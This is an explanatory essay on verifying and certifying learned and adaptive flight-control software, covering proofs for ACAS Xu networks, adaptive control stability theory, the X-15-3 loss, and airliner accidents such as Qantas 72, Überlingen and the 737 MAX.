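For ACAS Xu, engineers can translate "the intruder is close and directly ahead" into a range for each of the five inputs, such as distance and angle. The set D is then a five-dimensional box, and everyone can agree on what it contains.

A network that looks for a runway in a million-pixel camera image should report one if the image shows one. To prove that it always does, someone has to define D, the set of all pixel arrays that show a runway. Nobody knows how to write that definition, and if engineers could, they might not need the network. The definition would have to include runways in rain, at dusk and half hidden by a hill, and exclude a straight road that looks much the same.

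Researchers can prove a narrower property called local robustness, which means that small changes to the pixels of one image, labelled by a person, don't change the software's answer. Suppose each pixel of a one-million-pixel greyscale image may become one shade lighter or darker, or stay the same. That allows 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, a number with about 477,000 digits. A proof can cover all of them, but they all look like the same photograph. The proof doesn't cover the same runway seen from 50 feet to the left, because moving the camera changes many pixels by much more than one shade.

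Cofer considers perception the hardest use of machine learning to verify, because the networks are large and their requirements are hard to state. He asks whether developers could describe their data as scenes instead of pixels. A scene has parameters such as time of day, weather and camera position, and software can turn each scene into an image. The set D then becomes a range of scene parameters, which engineers can write down. But a proof about D would apply to the software's images, and somebody would still have to show that a real camera's images are similar enough for the proof to apply to them too.

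Another approach leaves the network out of the proof and represents only its mistakes. Brat describes using confusion matrices, which record how often a network reports each possible answer when another is true. For example, the network might miss 2% of the runways in a test set. A proof about the whole system can then treat perception as a source of random errors at these rates. This avoids defining a runway in pixels, but the rates come from test images. If fog makes the network miss 60% of runways and the test set contains no fog, the error rate in the proof is too low. Errors may also persist from one image to the next, so a proof that treats them as independent could greatly underestimate the risk of failure.

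### What the proofs establish about learned components

The ACAS Xu results disprove the claim that learned components cannot be verified, if that means nothing useful can be proved about them. Reluplex proved properties for every input in a continuous region, which testing can't do. The proofs connect requirements directly to the networks' behaviour, so they don't depend on a traceable design inside the networks. However, the networks were frozen, and engineers would have to rerun the proofs after retraining, whereas Jeannin's safe regions apply unchanged to a new version of the ACAS X table.

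The ten properties that Katz's group tested are not a complete specification, so a network could satisfy all ten and still behave badly in a region that none of them covers. Cofer thinks developers may be able to show that functions as simple as ACAS Xu have no unintended behaviour. One possibility is to prove that the networks agree closely with the table they replace. But close agreement could also preserve errors in the table, and the comparison with ACAS X shows that such tables can contain dangerous advice. Developers of networks that process camera images have no such table to compare with.

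None of the models includes a second intruder. Webster's distance model contains one other aircraft, the ACAS Xu inputs describe one, and Jeannin's model cannot represent the advisory that ACAS X uses for multiple threats. An aircraft that turns away from one intruder and into the path of another could therefore satisfy every proof described here. The ACAS X models also omit the ground and assume that the pilot obeys the advisory rather than, for instance, a conflicting instruction from a controller.

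The agent and ACAS X proofs assume that the software has accurate information. The network proofs don't need this assumption, because they cover every set of five input numbers in the region, accurate or not. But if a faulty sensor places an oncoming intruder far off to the side, the network may answer "clear of conflict", which is correct for its inputs but not for the actual encounter.

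## Flight trials of controllers that adapt or learn

Those proofs cover software that stays the same throughout a flight. Engineers have also flown controllers that adjust themselves in the air, beginning in the late 1950s with trials on the US Air Force's F-94 and F-101 jets. The early designs had no proofs of stability, and one was controlling an aircraft when it broke up, killing the pilot. Later designs had such proofs.

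### Gain scheduling and adaptation

A flight controller compares what the aircraft is doing with what the pilot asked for, and moves the control surfaces to correct the error. Its gain is how far it moves them for a given error. One gain rarely suits a whole flight, because a surface has to move a long way to have much effect in thin air, while the same movement at high speed near the ground could overstress the aircraft.

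The usual solution is gain scheduling. Jacklin (2008) explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that engineers design a conventional controller and then choose a set of gains for each of many combinations of airspeed, altitude and aircraft configuration. The flight computer looks up the set that matches the current conditions. Engineers can test each set separately with established methods, and they settle all the gains before approval, so the controller's logic is fixed.

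A table of gains works only if the computer can measure the conditions used to look them up. Airspeed is easy to measure, but an aircraft may have no sensor that detects the loss of half an aileron, and damage takes too many forms to list in a table. An adaptive controller instead computes its gains from how the aircraft responds.

### The adaptive law and its stability proof

Take an aircraft's roll rate, y, in degrees per second, and suppose that it follows the equation

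ẏ = ay + 2u,

where ẏ is how quickly the roll rate is changing, u is the controller's command to the ailerons, and a describes how the roll behaves if nobody touches the controls. In a healthy aircraft a is −1, so a roll dies away by itself. The controller has no measurement of a. (A real aircraft needs more equations than this, but the method is the same.)

The first ingredient is a reference model, which describes the response that the designers want:

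ẏₘ = −3yₘ + 3r.

Here r is the roll rate the pilot commands, and the model's roll rate yₘ closes about two-thirds of the gap to r in a third of a second. The tracking error e = y − yₘ is the difference between the real roll rate y and the model's.

The controller commands u = (3r − θy)/2, where θ is an adjustable gain. Substituting this into the first equation gives

ẏ = (a − θ)y + 3r,

which matches the reference model if θ = a + 3. For the healthy aircraft, that is 2. Now suppose damage changes a to +1, so that a roll speeds up by itself. If θ stays at 2, a command of 10 degrees per second produces a roll that builds towards 30. The gain needs to be 4.

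The adaptive law finds a better gain without measuring a:

θ̇ = γey.

The positive number γ sets how fast θ changes. If the aircraft is rolling right (y is positive) faster than the model (e is positive), the product of y and e is positive and θ rises. If it is rolling right too slowly, θ falls. The law also works for a roll to the left, because both signs reverse.

To prove that this is stable, let φ be the gap between θ and its ideal value a + 3. Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's gives ė = −3e − φy. Then define a single number that measures how wrong things are:

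V = e²/2 + φ²/(2γ).

The rate of change of V is V̇ = e(−3e − φy) + φey = −3e². This is never positive, so V can't grow, which means neither e nor φ can grow without limit. If the pilot's commands also stay within limits, the tracking error shrinks to zero. Control engineers call V a Lyapunov function, and many later adaptive controllers have proofs of this kind.

The proof doesn't show that θ reaches its ideal value. If the pilot commands no roll, y and e can both settle at zero, and θ then stops changing, whatever its value. Jacklin notes that this kind of learning needs persistent excitation, meaning enough movement to reveal how the aircraft behaves. Engineers can add small deliberate movements to the control signal, but the aircraft then flies less steadily. The proof also holds for any positive γ, however large, but Jacklin reports that high adaptation rates often cause rapid oscillations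 in practice.

The difference comes from the assumptions. The proof assumes that a stays constant while θ adjusts, that the sensor measures y exactly, that the ailerons move as far and as fast as the controller commands, with no delay, and that the first equation fully describes how the aircraft rolls.

Calling this controller adaptive and a conventional autopilot fixed is slightly odd, because the law θ̇ = γey never changes and θ is a number in memory, much like the accumulated error in an ordinary autopilot. The program can also be deterministic. In practice, the controller differs because it multiplies θ by y while both are changing, so the standard ways of measuring a conventional controller's stability margin do not apply. In 2008 Jacklin described the equivalent techniques for adaptive controllers as still in their infancy.

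### Rohrs's counterexample

By the early 1980s, theorists had proofs like this for a wide class of adaptive controllers. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examined what happens if the real system also has fast dynamics that the designers left out of the model, such as those from a slightly sluggish actuator or a structure that flexes.

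Their well-known example uses the same reference model and the same equation as the healthy aircraft above, although it isn't about an aircraft and its controller adjusts two gains instead of one. The missing dynamics are a lag between the command and its effect, which control engineers write as 229/(s² + 30s + 229). The lag lasts only a fraction of a second, so a designer could understandably ignore it.

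The roll controller would be stable at any θ without the lag, but the lag makes it unstable above a θ of about 34. Above that value, the corrections arrive so late that they reinforce the motion they should cancel, and the aircraft oscillates about 2.6 times a second with growing amplitude.

The adaptive law can raise θ to 34, far above its ideal value of 2. Suppose the pilot commands no roll and a small vibration reaches the sensor. The model's roll rate is zero, so e equals y, and the law becomes θ̇ = γy², which is never negative. The gain therefore rises slowly for as long as the vibration lasts and never comes back down. Once it passes 34, the growing oscillation raises it even faster.

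Rohrs and colleagues traced the general problem to two parts of the adaptive loop that have infinite gain, so a limited input can produce an unlimited output. A steady oscillation in the command at certain frequencies, or a disturbance at any frequency, could raise the controller's gain without bound. The existing algorithms had valid stability proofs, but the proofs assumed a complete model. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use these algorithms with confidence on systems with unmodelled dynamics.

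The result caused a long argument. When a journal published the paper two years later (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), it added an editor's note about the debate and a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. Researchers also began changing the algorithms, and a history by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists a series of these changes. Two simple ones are to stop adapting when the error is small and to put a ceiling on the gain. In the roll example, a ceiling of 10 would stop the gain's upward creep well short of 34. To choose a ceiling, though, engineers need at least a rough idea of the dynamics they left out.

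Later theory made some of these ideas rigorous. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems that don't change with time and whose states sensors can measure. Other researchers turned Rohrs's example into a flight test on a small unmanned aircraft, adding unmodelled dynamics artificially. They used L1 adaptive control, which filters the adaptive signal so that fast adaptation doesn't produce equally fast control movements. The aircraft stayed stable and predictable in simulation with the real hardware and in flight. This is good evidence that the old failure can be avoided, although the researchers chose which dynamics to add.

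### The MH-96 on the X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that dropped from a B-52 bomber and flew at up to six times the speed of sound. It climbed above most of the atmosphere, where control surfaces do almost nothing and small rockets have to turn the aircraft, then returned to thick air within a couple of minutes. Few aircraft have needed their control gains to change so much in one flight.

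The third X-15 (X-15-3) had Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive controller. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked. The controller had reference models for pitch and roll, and the roll model had the same one-third-second response as the example above. But it had no law like θ̇ = γey and no proof of stability. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the system was close to instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation small. It didn't need to measure airspeed or altitude.

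The MH-96 flew 65 times between December 1961 and November 1967. In simulations it coped with changes in the aircraft's aerodynamics that would have made an unaided X-15 unflyable. In flight, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s, except in thin air, where they preferred it.

It also had faults its designers knew about. The gain differed from its intended value most of the time, usually without consequence. Electrical noise or turbulence could look like the start of an oscillation and drive the gain too low. Slack in the mechanical linkages could hide an oscillation and leave the gain too high.

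The most serious problem involved the tail surfaces, which controlled both pitch and roll and could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. If the pitch gain was too high, even a modest pitch command could use up all of that speed. The resulting large signals also hid the small oscillation that the gain changer relied on, so the gain rose further. This briefly left the pilot without roll control on two flights.

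### The loss of X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took X-15-3 on a high-altitude flight with several experiments aboard. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives this timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | X-15-3 drops from the B-52 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | A motor in a wingtip experiment begins arcing and disturbs the electrical system for nearly three minutes |
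| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights |
| 10:31:40 | He begins a planned rocking of the wings, which goes too far, and the nose starts drifting right |
| 10:32:28 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to direct control of the small rockets with the left-hand stick |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells him he is in "real good shape" |
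| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

The controller's role is clearest in the last 17 seconds. According to NASA's short biography *Michael J. Adams*, Adams had come out of the spin high enough to have a good chance of rolling upright and landing. The air was quickly getting denser, so the gain needed to fall, but the oscillation kept the gain changer from reducing it. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 may also have contributed earlier. It fired the small rockets based on its gain, which electrical noise could lower, and this probably helps explain why the rockets worked only intermittently during the disturbance.

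Adams did not correct the drift in heading. The procedure also required him to disengage the MH-96 when he changed to the left-hand stick, but he apparently forgot. Barshi and colleagues think that disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. The accident board blamed the drift on distraction, a misreading of his display and possibly vertigo, though the later review found no evidence that disorientation had affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

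The display contributed to the misreading. The attitude indicator had a normal mode and an occasionally used precision mode. After switching sticks, Adams flew as if the indicator were in normal mode, but it was in precision mode. The board believed that the instruments were accurate, while an X-15 history from NASA (2015) calls the inertial flight instruments unreliable after the electrical trouble. Both could be true if the fault affected only some readings. In either case, Adams had no reliable backup at high altitude when the computer driving the instruments malfunctioned.

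People on the ground also missed chances to prevent the accident. Nobody had required the experimental equipment to pass environmental tests, because it wasn't critical to flight. Controllers saw the telemetry turn erratic a minute after launch, but they had no display of the aircraft's heading and kept telling Adams that he was on course. Barshi and colleagues judge that Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble.

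The accident is evidence against the MH-96, but only weak evidence against adaptation in general. The gain changer failed to do its job, in a way engineers had seen before. But it failed after a supersonic spin, for which the X-15 had no recommended recovery technique. In its 1971 account, NASA also blamed features peculiar to this installation, such as the shared tail surfaces and a mechanical control system designed before the MH-96. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), the accident was still the only fatal one in an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. Very few crewed vehicles have had such a system, however, so this record offers limited reassurance.

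### Would a proof have saved it?

Four decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the flight. They modelled the aircraft's motion and the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. The adaptive gains also began to oscillate. Unlike in the real flight, the wing rocking stayed within normal limits and the aircraft never recovered from the spin.

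A modern controller then replaced the MH-96 in the simulation. It combines a conventional controller, whose gains are scheduled for ten points along the planned flight, with an adaptive part that corrects for errors in the schedule. It measures more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96 and caps its adjustable gains. When a control surface reaches its travel limit, the controller calculates how much of the tracking error comes from that limit and doesn't adapt to that part. With the same 80% loss, the simulated aircraft completed its flight almost as well as it did with no failure.

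Dydek and colleagues concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with this controller, but their simulation doesn't support such a strong claim.

They chose the 80% loss because the electrical disturbance could have caused something like it, and because the new controller's equations have a term for that kind of failure. Their simulation left out the intermittent rockets, misleading display and overloaded pilot described in the timeline above, and used a simple autopilot in place of Adams. Their description of the control surfaces gives a limit on how far the surfaces can move but not on how fast, although the maximum rate was central to the final oscillation.

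The word "provably" also needs qualification. The supporting theorem, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* (Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky), shows that the system's motion stays bounded if the commands vary slowly enough. The analysis also approximates the aircraft's behaviour near its intended path, and an aircraft in a Mach 5 spin is far from that path. A more modest but still useful conclusion would be that modern adaptive control handles a sudden loss of control effectiveness much better than the MH-96 did. The journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more cautious and examines how the aircraft and controller "might have led" to the crash.

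### Neural networks on an F-15

In the 2000s NASA tested whether a neural network that learned in flight could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 with canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings. A conventional controller followed a reference model, and the network learned corrections from the remaining error. Engineers simulated damage by freezing one of the two horizontal tail surfaces, or by changing how the canards moved to make the aircraft less stable.

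Pilots then flew precise tasks, such as holding formation with another aircraft, with the network on and off. When the tail surface was frozen, adaptation generally improved the pitch response. But it left a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and reinforce each other. The stability proof for the roll controller treats r as an external input, but a real pilot reacts to what the aircraft does, so in effect two adaptive systems were controlling the aircraft at once.

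The main safeguards were software limits on the network's corrections and the pilot's ability to switch back to the ordinary controller. The damage was simulated, so it disappeared when the experiment ended. A pilot whose tail surface had really jammed would still have to fly the damaged aircraft.

### Machine-learning agents on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. In December 2022 machine-learning agents began flying it in a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). By September 2023 they were flying simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. They flew defensively at first, then made head-on passes within about 2,000 feet of the other aircraft.

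Unlike the MH-96 and the F-15's network, these agents did not adapt in flight. Developers trained them largely in simulation and updated them on the ground. DARPA reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, with more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agents at any time, but according to the Air Force they never had to do so during the dogfights.

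The 21 flights are an impressive demonstration of how quickly a test team can change flight software and keep flying. They provide little evidence of reliability, because they amount to few hours and the software kept changing.

Permission for such a flight also differs from civil certification. To approve an experiment, a test organisation must be satisfied that one aircraft is safe enough to fly a stated set of manoeuvres in chosen airspace, with trained people ready to take over. A civil certificate has to cover ordinary crews and passengers for decades, in whatever weather and traffic they meet. Jacklin similarly says that a military operator in restricted airspace may tolerate some failures that would be unacceptable in a commercial aircraft.

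### Which certification objectives are hard to meet

When Jacklin wrote, the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight controller for the national airspace. Of 25 items required under DO-178B, he judged only six to be harder for adaptive software than for conventional software. Four of these are the performance requirements, the detailed software requirements, the verification plan and the test cases. The other two, the overall certification plan and the life-cycle records, are harder partly because of those four. He saw no special difficulty with source code, traceability or configuration management.

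Some developers told Jacklin that existing methods could satisfy every item. He agreed that a manufacturer could write all the documents, but he was concerned that DO-178B gives no measure of whether they are good enough. That judgement falls to the FAA and its representatives, who had no earlier approval of an adaptive controller to compare with.

In a 2015 NASA contractor study, Bhattacharyya and colleagues looked beyond flight control to artificial intelligence algorithms that might take over decisions from pilots. They sorted the algorithms by type and looked for certification gaps for each type.

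The FAA's own study, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, reached a conclusion that is easy to miss in the broader debate. It covered neural networks, genetic algorithms, programs that modify themselves and several kinds of adaptive control, and found these so varied that it was extremely difficult to say how well DO-178C fits adaptive systems in general. For one specific system, the question has an answer. The team therefore chose an example controller and assessed it against each DO-178C objective. They also proposed extra objectives for the system as a whole, because much of the difficulty arises before anyone writes software requirements. (The report is research and not FAA policy.)

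At least two kinds of system fit existing practice. One is gain scheduling, for the reasons Jacklin gives. Another is the expert system, a program that automates procedures people already know. Wilkinson and colleagues say aviation already uses expert systems safely to advise people.

The roll controller described earlier falls somewhere in between. Its adaptive law is one line of code, which an inspector can easily trace to a requirement. Structural coverage is as easy to reach as it is for a neural network, but it doesn't show what happens when θ reaches 34. For that, engineers need an aircraft-level requirement, for example that the roll rate must return to within 2 degrees per second of the reference model within three seconds of the aileron losing up to half its effect. Someone must first decide that half is a large enough loss to cover, and engineers can then test the requirement and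 perhaps prove it for a model.

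## Accidents and incidents outside the conditions designers considered

Engineers who write fixed logic also have to decide in advance which failures to cover. Airliners with conventional, certified software have sometimes met conditions that their designers left out, and investigators have traced a few of these cases to a particular assumption. Some other accidents came as a surprise because the manufacturer had listed the event but misjudged how dangerous it was.

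### Warsaw: detecting a landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw. After landing, an airliner slows with wheel brakes, reverse thrust and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift. Ground spoilers and reverse thrust can be disastrous in the air, so the A320's logic blocked them until it detected a landing.

According to the official Polish report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed, reverse thrust required enough weight to compress the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers required either the same compression or wheel speeds above 72 knots on both sides. The pilots could not override these requirements.

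The rules assumed that an aircraft on the ground soon puts weight on both main wheels or spins them up. The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and added 20 knots to their approach speed. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. But the wind had shifted to a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels did not touch firmly until nine seconds and 755 metres later. The spoilers and reversers then worked as designed. The wheel brakes took about four more seconds, and the tyres slid on the water. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and one pilot and one passenger died.

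The nine seconds may have decided the outcome. Between the left wheels touching down and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed by about 1.95 metres per second squared. If it had slowed at that rate from the first touchdown, it would have stopped after about 2,730 metres, with 70 metres to spare. This estimate is optimistic, because wheels that carry little weight brake poorly. So the crew's speed and late touchdown had used up nearly all the margin. The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause, including the decision not to abandon the landing, and said the aircraft's design and gaps in its operations manual had affected what the crew did. Their report doesn't mention a change to the logic, but according to later accounts, Airbus reduced the load required on each side.

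### Qantas 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, the flight control computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pushed its nose down while it was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the commands to the way the computers filtered data on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

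The aircraft had three units that supplied this angle, and the computers normally averaged the values from units 1 and 2. If either value differed significantly from the other two, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out a single false reading, or spike, but the computers could use a second spike if it came 1.2 seconds after the first.

Unit 1 began sending spikes in many quantities, probably because its processor sometimes attached one quantity's label to another's value. Two minutes later, a pair of spikes with the wrong spacing made the computers command a dive. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

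Airbus's engineers had reviewed, tested and simulated the system in the early 1990s without finding the flaw. They could have found it, without foreseeing why a unit would send spikes, by exhaustively checking the filter against an environment model that lets one unit send any value at any time. Such a model includes spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The redesigned filter meets much the same standard, since incorrect data from any single unit no longer affects it, according to an ATSB safety notice (2011).

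The flawed filter still satisfied the certification rules. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous, not catastrophic, and knew of only one such event in 28 million flight-hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. That is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, below the guideline of 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failures. But a single event is weak evidence of the true rate. The method used earlier for test hours gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, slightly above the guideline.

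### Überlingen: two instructions that each might have worked

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft approached each other at right angles over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. Each carried version 7 of TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that preceded ACAS X. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the last minute before the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

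| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and both aircraft descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

BFU found no sign of a malfunction in either TCAS unit. The units had chosen opposite directions, as designed. BFU also judged that the controller's instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Either safeguard might have worked alone, but one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

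TCAS relied on pilots to obey it even when a controller contradicted it, but the rules did not make this clear. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, the Tupolev's operations manual gave controllers the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and international rules left the choice to the pilot. The Tupolev's copilot twice questioned the descent, but the crew continued.

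That night, one air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich.

TCAS could also reverse its advisories when the aircraft did the opposite of what was expected, but only if, among other conditions, they were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft at Überlingen started about 50 feet apart and descended together, so the logic never allowed a reversal. *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, lists this flaw as a contributory factor in that collision and in a 2001 accident near Yaizu in Japan.

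The flaw was not a complete surprise. According to Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, EUROCONTROL's experts had predicted difficulties with reversals, and European monitoring from 2001 then found them in practice. One airline had two such encounters in about 420,000 flight-hours between April 2001 and May 2002. Zeitlin and colleagues combined this rate with an estimated 0.46% chance that such an encounter would end in a collision:

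4.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 4.6 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight-hour.

That would mean about one mid-air collision in Europe every four years, a rate over 20 times the guideline for a catastrophic failure. With only two encounters to go on, the underlying rate is uncertain by a factor of about 30. Still, the monitoring gave far more information about the hazard than the accident did.

Recordings from the Boston area also tested the assumption that pilots obey TCAS. Most pilots failed to respond promptly and correctly, and a relatively high percentage moved the wrong way. The proofs about ACAS X described earlier depend on a similar assumption.

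BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS regardless of what a controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. Engineers also changed the program. According to the pilots' federation IFALPA, version 7.1 checks whether each aircraft is complying and can reverse the advisories if one isn't. It also relaxes the 100-foot condition. In one set of simulations of these encounters, the changes cut near collisions by 46%. Zeitlin and colleagues found that the old logic would be slightly safer if more than about 99% of pilots complied, but such high compliance looked unrealistic given the monitoring. According to EASA, the European Union required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

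### The 737 MAX: an event on the list, with the wrong rating

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a program called MCAS repeatedly moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

Boeing added MCAS to adjust how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor it was using read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS stopped when the pilots used their electric trim switches to bring the nose up, then started again about five seconds after they released the switches.

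Boeing had considered the possibility of a false MCAS activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the company had rated it "major" in normal flight, two grades below catastrophic. The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. Boeing tested false activations in a simulator but didn't simulate the sensor fault that would cause one. In the accidents, the same fault also made the control column shake and triggered airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had several problems to interpret at once.

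Some pilots did respond as Boeing had assumed. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew encountered the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed at their destination. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the trim but struggled to move the stabiliser by hand at high speed.

Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, with new simulator training for pilots.

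### JetBlue 1230 and the fleet-wide correction

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather and lost about 100 feet. The NTSB's preliminary text, which the blog Adam Report (2026) reproduced, records 22 minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble.

The French investigation bureau BEA reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably happened while control was switching between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). According to AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025), technicians found that one of them, ELAC 2, had malfunctioned.

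FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that Airbus's preliminary analysis pointed to "intense solar radiation" as a possible cause. High-energy particles can change data stored in a chip. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* describes how Airbus told operators on 28 November, four weeks after the upset, to replace ELAC version L104 with L103+. Aviation authorities made the change mandatory. The FAA's order covered about 545 aircraft, and press reports put the worldwide total at roughly 6,000. For most of them, the remedy was to go back to earlier software.

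Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, told Space.com that solar radiation was unremarkable that day and that a cosmic ray from beyond the solar system was a more likely cause. Either kind of particle could corrupt the same data, so the difference matters less for the design than for explaining the incident. A more serious possibility is that radiation wasn't involved at all. The NTSB issued its preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, but preliminary reports do not determine a probable cause, so Airbus's explanation remains provisional.

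### Which cases support the closed-world argument?

The cases fall into different groups, and only some of them involve something that designers left out.

| Case | Assumption that failed | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, 1993 | A landed aircraft soon presses on both main wheels or spins them up | Unlisted combination of events, with an operating limit also exceeded |
| Überlingen, 2002 | Pilots follow TCAS when a controller disagrees | Wrong assumption about interaction |
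| Qantas 72, 2008 | The filter removes false readings from one unit | Unlisted pattern of sensor data |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Pilots quickly recognise and counter a false MCAS activation | Known risk, misjudged |
| JetBlue 1230, 2025 | The new software tolerates corrupted data | Known risk, misjudged, if Airbus is right |

Qantas 72 is the clearest example of an event that designers had not considered. The 2002 Überlingen collision is a version of the earlier problem, in which each component's guarantee depends on an assumption that the other breaks, but here the components included pilots, a controller and several rulebooks. The risk was also partly known by then, because the Yaizu accident had happened the year before.

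Boeing had listed the false activation before the 737 MAX accidents but needed to analyze it better, so the accidents don't support the claim that designers can't list everything. Neither does the JetBlue case if a particle strike caused it, because the ATSB's 2011 report on Qantas 72 had already identified such strikes as an ongoing risk for airborne equipment. The ATSB couldn't tell whether a strike had started the spikes on Qantas 72.

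To decide whether an accident was an unlisted event, it seems more useful to ask whether the hazard analysis included the dangerous behaviour than whether it included every detail. Every accident contains some detail that nobody wrote down, so the stricter test would make every accident an unlisted event. The hazard analysis for MCAS did include the dangerous behaviour, although a defender of the closed-world argument could reply that nobody had listed the 737 MAX fault together with all the warnings it produced.

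Analysts can also misjudge an event they have seen many times. In 1991 a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. According to the FAA's *Boeing 767-300ER*, reversers had deployed before on a wide variety of aircraft with no record of severe control problems. Regulators had therefore concentrated on preventing deployments during take-off and landing, and the accident showed that beliefs about their effects in flight were "largely incorrect". Reverser deployment was a known hazard, but earlier cases had not revealed how dangerous it could be on this aircraft in these conditions.

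### The safety record, and an emergency that software handled

These cases are rare, which is the strongest evidence against a gloomy reading of them. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in about 5.8 million. Many of those aircraft relied on software whose designers could not have listed every event it might encounter. Given the low accident rate, the events designers didn't consider must either be extremely rare or usually end without disaster.

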